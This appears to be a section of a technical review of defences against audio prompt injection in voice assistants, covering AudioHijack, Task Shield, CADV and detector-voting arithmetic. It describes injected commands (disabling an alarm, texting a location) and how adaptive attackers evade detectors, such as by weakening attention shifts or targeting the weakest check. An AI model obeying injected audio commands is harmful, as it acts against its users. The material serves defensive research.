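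Overlapping speech is a problem for all of these tests. Recognisers make many mistakes when several people talk, even after their voices are separated, and different recognisers may make different mistakes. Distorting or cutting the mixed audio can also change which voice the recogniser follows. The transcripts may therefore disagree even when there is no attack.

An attacker who knows about a distortion can prepare for it. Sadasivan and colleagues expect attackers to do this for changes to the sampling rate. A defender might choose distortions at random, but the attacker could prepare for a range of them.

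### Testing the idea on AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues adapted several of these tests to AudioHijack, but first they had to replace WaveGuard's character error rate. A speech recogniser should produce nearly the same transcript each time, but an audio-language model can answer a request in many acceptable ways, so different wording doesn't necessarily indicate an attack.

They compared the model's predictions instead. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers measured how far these probabilities moved when they changed the sound:

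D = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the set of probabilities before the change and q is the set afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The sum is zero if p and q are identical.

Suppose there were only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. If distortion changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, D is about 0.004. If it changes them to 0.50 and 0.50, D is about 0.88, which would suggest that the original prediction was fragile.

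The researchers summarised each test by its area under the curve, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The area was below 0.6 for all four of WaveGuard's types of distortion.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. WaveGuard's distortions may not remove AudioHijack's perturbations, which resemble natural echoes, and the probabilities may be too unstable to use as evidence. Because the probabilities may be at fault, the result doesn't show that WaveGuard fails against attacks on ordinary speech recognisers. Adding a recogniser to restore the original measure might not help, since AudioHijack aims to change the model's response, not necessarily the transcript.

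Masking some of the audio tokens and measuring the change in the model's predictions worked better. The area under the curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 and was higher when fewer tokens were masked. The researchers suggest that the model's predictions for adversarial sound are so confident that masking changes them less than expected.

The equal error rates were still 21% to 36%. Even at the best setting, the detector would miss about one attack in five and flag about one harmless recording in five. It could support a wider defence but would be too inaccurate to block requests on its own.

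### Looking inside the model

The most successful test measured attention, the weights a language model uses to decide how much each part of its input influences the next token. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention towards the doctored recording and away from the user's request. Chen and colleagues calculated:

D_attn = W_data − W_ctx

W_data is the attention on the recording, and W_ctx is the attention on the user's request and other context. A model calculates attention many times in parallel, so D_attn is a long list of differences between the two. The researchers compressed these lists and trained a simple classifier on them to separate harmless recordings from attacks.

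The classifier detected 93% of attacks (a recall of 0.93), and 98% of its alarms were real (a precision of 0.98). If there were equal numbers of attacks and harmless recordings, these figures would correspond to a false positive rate of about 1.9%.

A further test used an adaptive attacker who knew about the classifier and shifted the model's attention less strongly. Recall fell to 0.69 and precision to 0.90. Assuming equal numbers of attack and benign samples, as before, the false positive rate would be about 7.7%. The weaker attack was nearly as effective, with a success rate at most 10 percentage points lower.

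The attacker therefore gains a lot from this compromise. If the original attack works 90% of the time and the weaker one 80%, and detection doesn't depend on whether an attack works, the share of attempts that both work and escape detection rises from about 6% to 25%. The defender could also train the classifier on weaker attacks, but some would probably still get through because their attention patterns overlapped with those of harmless recordings.

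A company can run this test on its own model, but an outside developer using the model through an online service usually can't see its attention weights. The test also requires separating the recording from the user's request. That is straightforward when someone uploads a file and types or speaks a question about it. In a live mixture, the same audio tokens contain both the user's voice and the injected sound, so there is no boundary between W_data and W_ctx.

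## Can the words reveal an injected command?

An assistant can recognize an injected command from its words if the command is unrelated to what the user wants and the assistant knows which words are the user's. In tests on text, checking instructions and actions against the user's request cut the attack success rate from 48% to 2%. Results with audio have been much worse, partly because many audio-language models treat two people's speech as one person's.

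Semantic validation means judging from the words and their context whether a command plausibly came from the user. A designer can check whether the sound is intelligible speech, whether the speaker was addressing the assistant, whether the instruction fits the user's current task, and whether the assistant's planned action follows from the request. Each check catches different mistakes, but an injected command can pass several of them.

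### Is it intelligible speech?

The simplest check transcribes the sound and rejects it if the transcript contains no usable words. *Reject or Not?* (2025), a benchmark for smart-home assistants, lists doorbells, barking pets and background television among the sounds that trigger commands by mistake. It also includes requests such as "open", which contain real words but don't specify what to open.

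A speech recogniser picks the best-fitting words even when none fit well, so unclear audio can still produce a clear transcript. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, a Samsung study, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) therefore compare the assistant's usual transcript with one from a second model. If the two disagree, the usual recogniser may have matched an unclear sound to the nearest valid phrase.

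This check would catch a fan or a slammed door that a separator has put on its own track. It misses any command in clear speech and can miss speech disguised as noise. The models in AudioAgentSecurity often followed commands that sounded like noise, even though an ordinary speech recogniser might find no words in them. A defence that labels a track as noise should therefore keep it from reaching the assistant.

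### Is it addressed to the assistant?

Device-directed speech detection separates requests to an assistant from other speech nearby. People tend to talk to machines more loudly, more slowly and at a higher pitch than they talk to each other, so some detectors work from the sound alone. Others also use a transcript, the recent conversation or which app is open.

*Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (Chi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained at Apple with about 5 million parameters, small enough to run on the device. It learned partly by copying a speech-recognition model 16 times its size. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from Attention Labs that can work without a wake word. Saraswat and colleagues gave a language model the transcript along with details of the sound and the device.

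| Detector and test | Other speech accepted | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, two-word wake phrase | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Chi and colleagues, one-word wake phrase | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Chi and colleagues, follow-up with no wake word | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, microphones only | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Saraswat and colleagues, language model | 74.6% | 10.9% |
| Saraswat and colleagues, with learning from mistakes | 59.3% | 6.5% |

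The first three rows are equal error rates. All three groups tested their own systems on private recordings, so readers can't use the table to rank the detectors. The Samsung test was probably the hardest, because its unwanted speech had already activated a commercial assistant and its requests contained noise, cut-off words or other problems. Lowering the language model's threshold reduced the share of unwanted speech it accepted from 75% to 45%, but it then rejected 21% of the requests.

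The software in the last row learns from users' reactions. If someone cancels or ignores a response, the software stores the conditions as a likely false activation. If someone repeats a request, the software probably rejected the first attempt wrongly. Some of the recordings that supplied these patterns were also in the test, which may make the result look better than it should. On 180 separate mistakes by the original classifier, the patterns corrected 54%. They would be less useful against an attacker, because a user who doesn't notice a command has no reason to cancel it.

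Some requests are ambiguous without their history. "Turn that on" could be meant for the assistant or for someone standing by the lamp. Kim and colleagues built a detector that uses the previous eight seconds of interaction. Removing this history from the version that also uses a camera reduced its F1 score, which combines missed requests and false alarms, from 0.95 to 0.57 out of 1. They deliberately included many ambiguous utterances, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. A television raised the share of unwanted speech that triggered the detector from 2.1% to 7.8%.

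Working out who someone is talking to is even harder. In *BEARING* (2026), a study of group conversations, the best models correctly judged whether a speaker was addressing one listener or the whole group for 55% to 56% of utterances. Always answering "group" would have been right 47% of the time. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier test on three-person conversations, in which GPT-4o identified the addressee 80.9% of the time. Always giving the most common answer scored 80.6%.

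Device-directed speech detection can filter out a colleague saying "send me the link" to somebody else, but not an attacker saying the same words to the assistant. A defence that has separated the voices must therefore treat speech directed at the assistant as normal on the user's track but suspicious on any other. This can help to clear harmless bystanders, though it depends on how well the voices are separated and on knowing which track is the user's.

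### Does it fit the user's task?

In AudioAgentSecurity, the injected command is to turn off the burglar alarm, but the user had asked only for more air conditioning. Checking whether a command fits the user's current task should catch this.

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a check of this kind for assistants that read text. It protects against instructions that an attacker hides in a source the assistant consults, such as a web page or calendar entry. Task Shield tests whether an instruction helps with something the user requested, rather than whether it is harmful.

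The shield first uses a language model to turn the user's message into a list of tasks. When the assistant fetches outside information, the model extracts every instruction from it, including indirect ones. It then gives each instruction e a score between 0 and 1 for its contribution to each user task t, and adds the scores:

S(e) = Σ s(e, t)

The shield flags an instruction only if S(e) is zero. In one example, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day and for a summary of each. Looking up the calendar scores 0.9, so the shield allows it. The calendar also contains a planted instruction to email a stranger, which scores 0. The shield then passes the calendar entry to the assistant with a warning and a reminder of what the user wanted.

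Jia and colleagues chose a graded score because a plain yes or no was too crude for steps that help indirectly. But a score of 0.1 is enough to pass, so an attacker's command needs only a slight connection to the user's task.

The check also has little basis for rejecting a command when the user delegates the details. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to complete a to-do list. The list then defines the tasks, and paying a bill is a reasonable item. In audio, a user might similarly play a voice message and ask the assistant to do whatever the caller wants. An injected request in that message would fit the task as well as a genuine one.

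### Does the action follow from the request?

The last check is on the assistant's planned actions. Task Shield compares each planned tool call with the user's tasks, blocks any call that contributes to none of them, and prompts the assistant to reconsider.

Unlike any acoustic check, this approach doesn't depend on the form of the injected audio, because an attack that misuses a tool ends in a readable tool call. In Liu and colleagues' phone demonstration, for example, texting a live location to a stranger didn't follow from the user's request for the weather and a route.

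The check would miss an attack that influences a choice the user has left open. If the user asks for a table at a good restaurant nearby and the injected audio promotes a particular one, booking that restaurant still follows from the request. The check also can't stop an attack that only makes the assistant give a false answer, because there is no tool call to inspect.

Jia and colleagues tested the whole shield with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated travel, office, banking and messaging tasks. Under the strongest of three attacks, the shield reduced the attacker's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07%. The assistant also completed 69.79% of the users' tasks, up from 50.08%, because the attack diverted it less often. With the shield, the attack succeeded most often on banking tasks, at 6.25%.

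A smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini on the messaging tasks tested the shield's two checks separately and together. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time without a defence, 7.6% when the shield checked only tool calls, 4.8% when it checked only incoming text, and just under 1% when it did both. The percentages match a test with 105 attacks, so the three versions let through about eight, five and one. Of these versions, the assistant completed the most user tasks when the shield checked only incoming text, at 64% compared with 50% for the full shield.

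These results are promising but fairly narrow. Jia and colleagues ran each task once and used existing attacks that weren't designed to get past the shield. The shield also calls a language model for every response and every piece of fetched text, which would slow a spoken conversation.

A bigger obstacle to using Task Shield on live audio is that it treats everything in the user's message as trusted, and in mixed audio the injected command looks like part of that message. Task Shield would add the command to its list of user tasks, so the attacker's action would match the list.

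The defence therefore must identify which words are the user's before it can check anything against them. If the user uploads a recording, the shield could treat it like a web page. For live speech, the assistant could build the task list only from the track that matches the user's voice, or ask the user to confirm an unexpected action.

### Asking the model to catch the attack

Chen and colleagues tested two defences based on meaning against AudioHijack, their adversarial perturbations. Neither worked well on the small model Voxtral-Mini.

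The first defence put examples of harmless and injected exchanges in the prompt as a warning. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for refusals and phishing links. The researchers had prepared the attack audio for a model without the warning, so the success rate might fall even less if an attacker expected the warning.

For the second defence, Chen and colleagues asked the model to compare its answer with the user's instruction and report any inconsistency. This review caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. It did better against openly malicious behaviour, but almost always missed attacks that made the model refuse an ordinary request or claim that it couldn't hear the recording, which the researchers call auditory blindness.

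Both kinds of answer stay on the subject. If a user asks for a summary of a meeting and the model replies that it can't hear any speech, the reply contains no strange link, unknown recipient or unrelated task. Such answers also resemble genuine faults, since models sometimes do refuse harmless requests or receive unusable recordings, so the text of the answer can't show whether the excuse is true.

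Checking the answer against other evidence could help reveal an injected command. If the assistant says it can't hear the audio, a separate speech recogniser that finds ten minutes of clear conversation in the recording would contradict it. If the assistant refuses to answer, a designer could give the transcript to a text model and see whether it refuses too. Chen and colleagues didn't test either method, and an attacker might prepare audio that also disrupts the recogniser.

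The contrast with Task Shield does not prove that semantic checks fail on audio. Task Shield protected larger models against written instructions, and AgentDojo counts attacks that achieve a specific goal with tools, while many of AudioHijack's attacks only change an answer. AudioHijack's perturbations also act on the model itself, so using the same model for a second check is a weak safeguard. A separate model might do better if it receives only a trusted copy of the request and the proposed tool call.

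### One speaker or two?

A transcript of one person changing their mind can look the same as a transcript of two people disagreeing. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether to order the new pasta, followed by a suggestion to get the usual. If one person said both, the assistant should order the usual, but if someone else made the suggestion, the user hasn't decided yet.

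Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, TPI-Bench, and a training set, TPI-Train, to study these third-party interruptions. A language model wrote interruptions for 26 kinds of situation, such as corrections, suggestions and irrelevant remarks, and a speech synthesiser read them in a second voice. The main test has 2,000 interruptions. A model passes if it uses a helpful remark appropriately or ignores an unhelpful one.

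A companion test, Janus-Test, has 2,000 recordings in which one person speaks all the words, although the text could suggest an interruption. A model makes a mistake here if it responds as if a second person had spoken. In both tests, the words alone can't show whether the speaker changed, so a model has to detect whether the voice changes.

Five existing models passed the main test only 19% to 24% of the time. GPT-4o-audio gave nearly the same answers to matching one-voice and two-voice recordings, with an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

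Lee and colleagues then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, adding one kind of training data at a time.

| Training | Interruptions handled correctly | One speaker mistaken for two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 12% |
| Interruptions | 82% | 86% |
| Interruptions and ordinary requests | 82% | 67% |
| The same, plus speaker-aware examples | 83% | 16% |

Training on interruptions taught the model to recognise wording that sounds like an interruption, so it reported a second person even in the one-voice recordings. The training had seemed to solve the problem before the researchers used those recordings. Adding ordinary single-speaker requests to the training data helped only a little, because their wording rarely resembles an interruption.

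The speaker-aware examples kept the model from relying on wording. Lee and colleagues took ambiguous transcripts from the interruption data and recorded them again in the user's voice alone, so the same words required different responses depending on the number of voices. They released 88,000 training instances in all, about 80,000 of them with two speakers.

The improvement carried over to real speech, but with a lower success rate. On 100 recordings from meetings, a television comedy and volunteers, the share of interruptions handled correctly rose from 17% to 60%. Telling the untrained model that several people were present was far less effective. Its score on the main test rose from 24% to 37%, even though each prompt also included an instruction to use or ignore the second speaker.

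These results show that training can make a model more sensitive to a change of voice, which is encouraging for a defence against injected audio. But the trained model still acts on a second speaker's remarks if they seem to help with the user's goal, including corrections and suggestions, and an attacker could phrase a command as one of those. A designer could use the same training method with a stricter rule, for example that other people may supply information but never authorise an action.

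The test speech in TPI-Bench was also easy to hear, because the benchmark includes only recordings that a speech recogniser transcribed without error. This filter would exclude most whispers, commands disguised as noise and heavily overlapping voices. TPI-Bench therefore tests whether a model can detect a clearly audible second speaker, but it does not test resistance to hidden speech.

### Can models connect a voice with a rule?

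A model that detects a change of voice must also keep track of what each person is allowed to do. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VoxPrivacy*, using secrets instead of commands. One person tells the assistant something private, and later either the same person or someone else asks about it. The assistant should reveal the secret only to the person who shared it.

In the easier version, the speaker says the information should stay between them and the assistant. In the harder version, the model must infer that the information is private from its content, such as worry about medical results. The table gives the share of correct decisions in English, and guessing would get about half right.

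| Model | Told to keep the secret | Must infer that it is private |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48% | 50% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 66% |
| Kimi-Audio after extra training | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with speaker labels | 88% | 85% |

The open models could follow the conversations but failed when the right answer depended on who was asking. When the researchers replaced the secret with a fact that anyone could know, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 90% of the questions correctly and Kimi-Audio 92%.

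Wang and colleagues' results suggest that voice processing is a bigger barrier than common sense, although the researchers conclude the opposite from the gap between the labelled text and the best speech model. The last row uses the same Gemini model as the third, but with written words and a label for each speaker. This raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the easier version and 30 in the harder one. With labels, the model was only 3 points less accurate when it had to infer that something was private. Some of the gain may come from avoiding misheard words, but a model that can apply the rule to labelled text clearly has much of the common sense it needs.

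Extra training greatly improved Kimi-Audio's performance, including on 586 recordings by 18 volunteers. The trained model was less reliable when the two speakers' voices were similar, with accuracy in the easier version of the test falling from 84% to 78%. Newer Gemini models may do better than the ones tested.

In *VoxPrivacy*, people also speak one after another, which is easier for a model to handle than overlapping speech. If a model can't apply a simple rule to two voices in separate turns, it is unlikely to protect a user whose speech overlaps with an attacker's. A designer could run a speaker check first and give the model its results as labels, but if the check labeled an attacker's command as the user's, the command would have the user's authority.

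## What happens to errors when several detectors must agree?

Requiring several detectors to agree before blocking a command prevents most false alarms but lets more attacks through, because an attacker has to fool only one detector. CADV, which uses this rule, cut the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 13.9% in its developers' benchmark.

### Three rules for three detectors

An agreement rule combines the verdicts of several detectors into one decision. Suppose an assistant has three detectors that each flag 95% of injected commands and 10% of harmless inputs. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

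If all three detectors must flag an input before the assistant blocks it, the detection rate is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, and the false positive rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

If any one flag is enough, an attack is missed only when no detector flags it. The chance of this is 0.05³, or about 0.01%, so the detection rate is about 99.99%. The chance that no detector flags a harmless input is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the false positive rate is 27.1%.

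If two of the three detectors must flag an input, any of three pairs could do so while the remaining detector does not. For an attack, each pair has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The three pairs add up to 13.5%, and the 85.7% chance that all three detectors flag the attack brings the total to 99.3%. The same calculation for harmless inputs gives 2.7% plus 0.1%, or 2.8%.

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms at 30 harmless commands a day |
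|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 95% | 10% | 3 a day |
| All must flag | 85.7% | 0.1% | About 1 a month |
| Two of three must flag | 99.3% | 2.8% | Almost 1 a day |
| Any one may flag | 99.99% | 27.1% | About 8 a day |

Two-of-three voting raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than a single detector. Requiring all three detectors to flag the audio produces by far the fewest false alarms, but it misses one attack in seven, compared with one in 20 for a single detector.

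A designer can recover some of those missed attacks by lowering each detector's threshold. In the invented test in the first section, a detector with a low threshold caught 98% of attacks and flagged 12% of harmless inputs. If three independent detectors with those rates must all flag an input, together they would catch 94.1% of attacks and flag only 0.17% of harmless inputs. Under the "any one may flag" rule, the designer should choose high thresholds instead, because a false alarm from any detector is enough to flag a harmless input.

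### When detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors that examine the same sound are unlikely to make independent errors. Without independence, their individual error rates only set limits on the combined error rate.

If three detectors each miss 50 of 1,000 attacks, a rule that all three must flag an input catches between 85% and 95% of the attacks. It catches 950 if all three miss the same 50, but only 850 if no two detectors miss the same attack, because the misses then add up to 150. If each detector also raises false alarms on 100 of 1,000 harmless inputs, the combined false alarm rate is 10% when those are the same 100 inputs and zero when no input triggers all three.

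| Rule | Possible detection rates | Possible false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| All must flag | 85% to 95% | 0% to 10% |
| Two of three must flag | 92.5% to 100% | 0% to 15% |
| Any one may flag | 95% to 100% | 10% to 30% |

Two-of-three voting can produce more false alarms than a single detector. If three detectors raise 300 false alarms in total on 1,000 harmless inputs, they average 100 each. If those false alarms always came in pairs, with two detectors flagging the same input, voting would wrongly flag 150 inputs.

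Under "all must flag", shared mistakes reduce missed attacks but increase false alarms. Suppose three detectors each have a 10% false positive rate. If their mistakes were independent, all three would flag only 0.1% of harmless inputs. Now suppose 5% of harmless inputs include a nearby conversation and all three detectors flag every one of these, while their other false positives remain independent. The combined false positive rate is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. CADV has this kind of weakness because a colleague's voice can trigger all of its checks.

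Checking the detectors two at a time can miss the problem. Imagine that each pair flags 1% of harmless inputs together, exactly as independence predicts, but that the third detector always joins in. All three then agree on 1% of harmless inputs, ten times the expected rate. The safest approach is to run the whole system on realistic recordings and count its errors. If the detectors work in sequence, a designer can also measure each one on the inputs that the earlier ones flagged and multiply those rates:

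P(all flag) = P(A flags) × P(B flags, given A) × P(C flags, given A and B)

This formula is always correct, whereas multiplying the three overall rates is correct only if the errors are independent.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

real share = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of commands that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, a million commands include 100 attacks. The "all must flag" rule catches about 86 of them but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless commands, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

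When two of three detectors must agree, about 99 alarms are real and 28,000 are false, so 0.35% of alarms are real. That share falls to about 0.04% if any one detector can raise an alarm. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 85.7%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01%.

The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption. Most users may never encounter an attack, while a targeted user might face many. The calculation still shows why a designer might choose "all must flag" even though it misses attacks, and why an alarm on its own is weak evidence that someone is attacking the user.

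### How many detectors must an attacker fool?

The calculations so far apply only if attackers don't adapt to the detectors. An attacker who knows the system can target its weakest detector. If all three detectors must flag a command to block it, an attacker who can fool one of them every time is never caught, however good the other two are. The attacker has to fool two detectors under two-of-three voting, and all three if any one can block the command.

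When all detectors must agree, an attacker can also avoid most detection by partly defeating just one. Suppose three detectors each catch 95% of attacks, and the attacker lowers one detector's rate to 20%. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to flag an attack catches only 18% of attacks. Requiring two of the three catches 92%, and requiring only one catches 99.8%.

Requiring an attacker to fool several detectors does not guarantee that attacks will fail. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three defences that combined several components to protect neural networks from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Two of the defences used components chosen to work well together, and the third combined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker could beat all three, and their individual components,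 with only small changes to the input.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues that using many more defences, and more varied ones, can stop attacks that a few would miss. It trains each weak defence on data transformed in a different way and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Different transformations work against different attackers, and two or three are rarely enough to cope with all of them. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues' result, since they tested particular combinations, but it gives little reason to trust a voice defence with three layers.

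A stricter alternative to voting is to reject any input on which the components disagree. This would clearly lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) raises the idea for one defence but leaves it as an exercise, so it is still unknown whether it would make the defence harder to attack. These three works concern neural-network classifiers in general, so they are only indirect evidence about voice assistants.

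Closer evidence comes from voice log-ins, which often pair a speaker check with a check for fake speech. An attacker must pass both checks (*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, 2025). In *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested one attack against six such pairs on a standard data set, and its success rate ranged from 30% to 97%.

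The range matters more to a defender than the maximum. In a second data set, the attack again succeeded least often against the same pair. Kamel and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two checks, because changes large enough to get past the fake-speech detector also made the voice less like the victim's. If they are right, designers should look for checks that are hard to pass together, as well as accurate separately. CADV's rule wouldn't benefit from such a conflict, because an attacker needs to pass only one of its checks.

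### Votes or scores?

A vote discards each detector's confidence score. A system can instead combine the scores and apply one threshold to the result. Researchers have studied this mainly for voice log-ins, where one check tests whether the voice is the user's and the other tests whether the speech is genuine.

*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* derives a rule for combining them from decision theory. If both kinds of wrong acceptance are equally costly, the rule can be written without logarithms as:

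combined = 1 / ((1 − ρ)/L_voice + ρ/L_genuine)

L_voice is how many times more likely the recording would be if it came from the user than if it came from another live person. L_genuine is the same ratio with fake speech in place of the other live person. The symbol ρ is the expected share of fakes among recordings that should be refused. Only L_voice counts when ρ is 0, and only L_genuine counts when ρ is 1.

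Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the system accepts a recording if its combined value is above 10. Recording A has values of 11 and 11, which combine to 11. Recording B has values of 9 and 10,000, which combine to about 18. The system accepts both and rates B higher. A vote that required each value to exceed 10 would accept A but reject B, because the 9 falls just short.

Averaging the scores causes a different problem, because an excellent imitation could make up for clear signs of synthesis. If L_voice is 1,000 and L_genuine is 0.1, the voice matches very well but the recording is ten times more likely to be fake. The formula gives 0.2, which is evidence against acceptance, but averaging the logarithms of the two values gives the equivalent of 10, which favours it.

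Tests on ASVspoof 5 support the formula. They used a weighted error score that counted accepting a fake as twice as bad as accepting the wrong live speaker and 20 times as bad as rejecting the user. On the development data, replacing the average with the formula cut this score from 0.721 to 0.366. With newly trained classifiers for each check, the same change cut it from 0.335 to 0.250. These figures compare two ways of combining scores, so they don't show how much worse a hard vote would perform.

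Detectors often produce scores on different scales, so a system must calibrate them before combining them. In this study, calibration meant multiplying each score by one learned number and adding another. This made little difference to the speaker check, but it reduced a measure of error in the fake-speech scores from 7.08 to 0.37. *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Kinnunen and Hanilçi, 2025) explores combining scores in more than one stage, where the second stage uses the first stage's results and the original score.

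Designers can also train both checks together to minimise the combined cost. On the final test data, joint training reduced the cost from 0.251 to 0.196 and the equal error rate for fake speech from 11.9% to 7.6%. But the equal error rate for telling speakers apart rose from 4.2% to 8.0%, because the combined cost weighted errors on fakes most heavily. Joint training with these weights would therefore be a poor choice for an assistant that mainly needs to reject people nearby.

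The threshold also has to work on new data. With a threshold fixed in advance on the development data, the jointly trained system's cost on the final test rose from 0.196 to 0.210. The increase would probably be larger in a noisy home, which differs more from the development data than the final test does.

### How CADV reaches a decision

CADV makes its decision with hard votes. Liu and colleagues designed it to examine audio before an assistant receives it.

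MossFormer2 splits the sound into two tracks, and an energy gate then flags the input if the second track is loud enough relative to the user's.

The speaker check then flags the input if the two tracks' CAM++ embeddings differ by more than a threshold, which varies with the second track's relative loudness.

Liu and colleagues don't give the formula for this threshold. The natural choice would be to require stronger evidence of a difference when the second track is quiet. To use invented numbers, the check might flag a loud track if its similarity is below 0.5, but a quiet one only if it is below 0.3. It would then flag a stranger's voice with a similarity of 0.4 if the voice was loud, but miss it if it was quiet. That would prevent false alarms but help an attacker who keeps the command faint.

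Finally, a speech recogniser transcribes the second track. The transcript filter checks the text against a list of meaningless sounds and measures its length. It flags the input only if the transcript appears to contain meaningful words and is long enough, so it should not flag laughter or interjections.

Liu and colleagues call this semantic filtering, but it is much simpler than checking a command against the user's task. "Turn off the alarm" and "I'll see you after lunch" are both meaningful, so either could pass. The filter might also miss a genuine attack if the command is very short or the recogniser can't make out the words.

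CADV blocks the input only if all three checks flag it:

block = loud enough AND different voice AND meaningful words

The table shows what should happen if each check works as intended.

| Second track | Loud enough | Different voice | Meaningful words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint trace of the user's speech | No | – | – | Allow |
| Loud leakage from the user's track | Yes | No | – | Allow |
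| Somebody laughing | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| Stranger giving a command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block |
| Colleague on the phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block |
| Command in a clone of the user's voice | Yes | No | – | Allow |

Each of the three checks rules out a different harmless explanation for the second track, rather than detecting attacks on its own. Two-of-three voting would therefore suit CADV badly, despite its good results in the arithmetic. It would block another person's laughter if it was loud, even without any words. It would also block leakage from the user's own speech if it was loud and contained meaningful words.

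Combining the detectors' scores might work better than requiring them all to agree. A track just below the energy gate could still count as suspicious if its voice was clearly different and its words were intelligible. CADV's variable speaker threshold is a small step in this direction because it lets a track's loudness affect how the system judges the voice.

### Before and after CADV

Liu and colleagues measured CADV's effect on the ten disguises in their AudioAgentSecurity benchmark. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of previously successful attacks that CADV prevented.

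| Disguise | Success without CADV | Success with CADV | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic (DolphinAttack) | 81.55% | 33.95% | 58% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.50% | 25.09% | 67% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% | 60% |
| High frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% | 97% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% | 67% |
| Noise-like texture | 48.95% | 6.18% | 87% |
| Altered speed | 42.32% | 20.36% | 52% |
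| Scrambled spectrum | 32.95% | 2.32% | 93% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.59% | 0.68% | 91% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% | 90% |
| Unweighted mean | 49.4% | 13.9% | 72% |

CADV substantially reduced the number of successful attacks, but about a third of ultrasonic commands and more than a quarter of foreign-language ones still succeeded. The smallest relative reduction was for speech with altered speed, where CADV prevented only about half of the successes. An attacker who could choose among the ten disguises could use the most effective one and succeed 33.95% of the time, compared with the average of 13.9%.

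The ultrasonic result also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' report that CADV has detection rates above 80% for several disguises and performs especially well on ultrasonic and high-frequency attacks. If CADV blocked every attack it detected, a success rate of 33.95% means it missed at least that share of ultrasonic attacks and detected no more than about 66%. Perhaps the researchers used different samples for the two measurements, or a detection didn't always lead to a block. They don't explain the difference.

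The study also doesn't show which part of CADV lets attacks through, because Liu and colleagues report no test that switched off one check at a time. Fast speech might produce an unreliable embedding, and a foreign-language command might confuse the speech recogniser, but a failed separation could explain either result.

CADV blocks an attack only if every check flags it, which allows a rough estimate of the lowest detection rate each check could have. If CADV's detection rate on those attacks is close to the 72% of successes it prevented, each check must have flagged at least about 72% of them. Three equally good, independent checks would each need a detection rate of about 90%. Alternatively, two checks could be nearly perfect while the third causes almost all the misses, which would call for a different repair.

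Removing a check from an "all must flag" system can't lower its detection rate or false positive rate if the other checks stay the same. Testing each layer would therefore show how many attacks it lets through and how many false alarms it prevents. If the transcript filter prevented few false alarms, for instance, CADV might do better without it.

Another missing measurement is how often the models completed users' requests with CADV running. An assistant that blocked every input would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also leave users' own requests undone. Liu and colleagues tested harmless speech with background noise, but that only shows how often CADV interferes when there is no attack.

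The benchmark's attacks were also not designed to get past CADV. An attacker needs to defeat only one check, so the after-CADV figures are best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Changing the prompt instead

Liu and colleagues compared CADV with two defences that change the model's prompt, which they call Sandwich Defense and Explicit Defense. A sandwich defence usually places a reminder of the intended task after untrusted material, while an explicit one tells the model not to follow injected instructions. Both add little computation because they need no separator, speaker model or speech recogniser.

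On Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the only model in this comparison, both prompts reduced attack success somewhat, but CADV reduced it more. Liu and colleagues argue that a prompt acts too late, after the model has processed the user's and the attacker's audio as one mixture.

One model is too few to rank the methods in general, especially since a defensive instruction helped some models much more than others in Hou and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was also relatively resistant to begin with.

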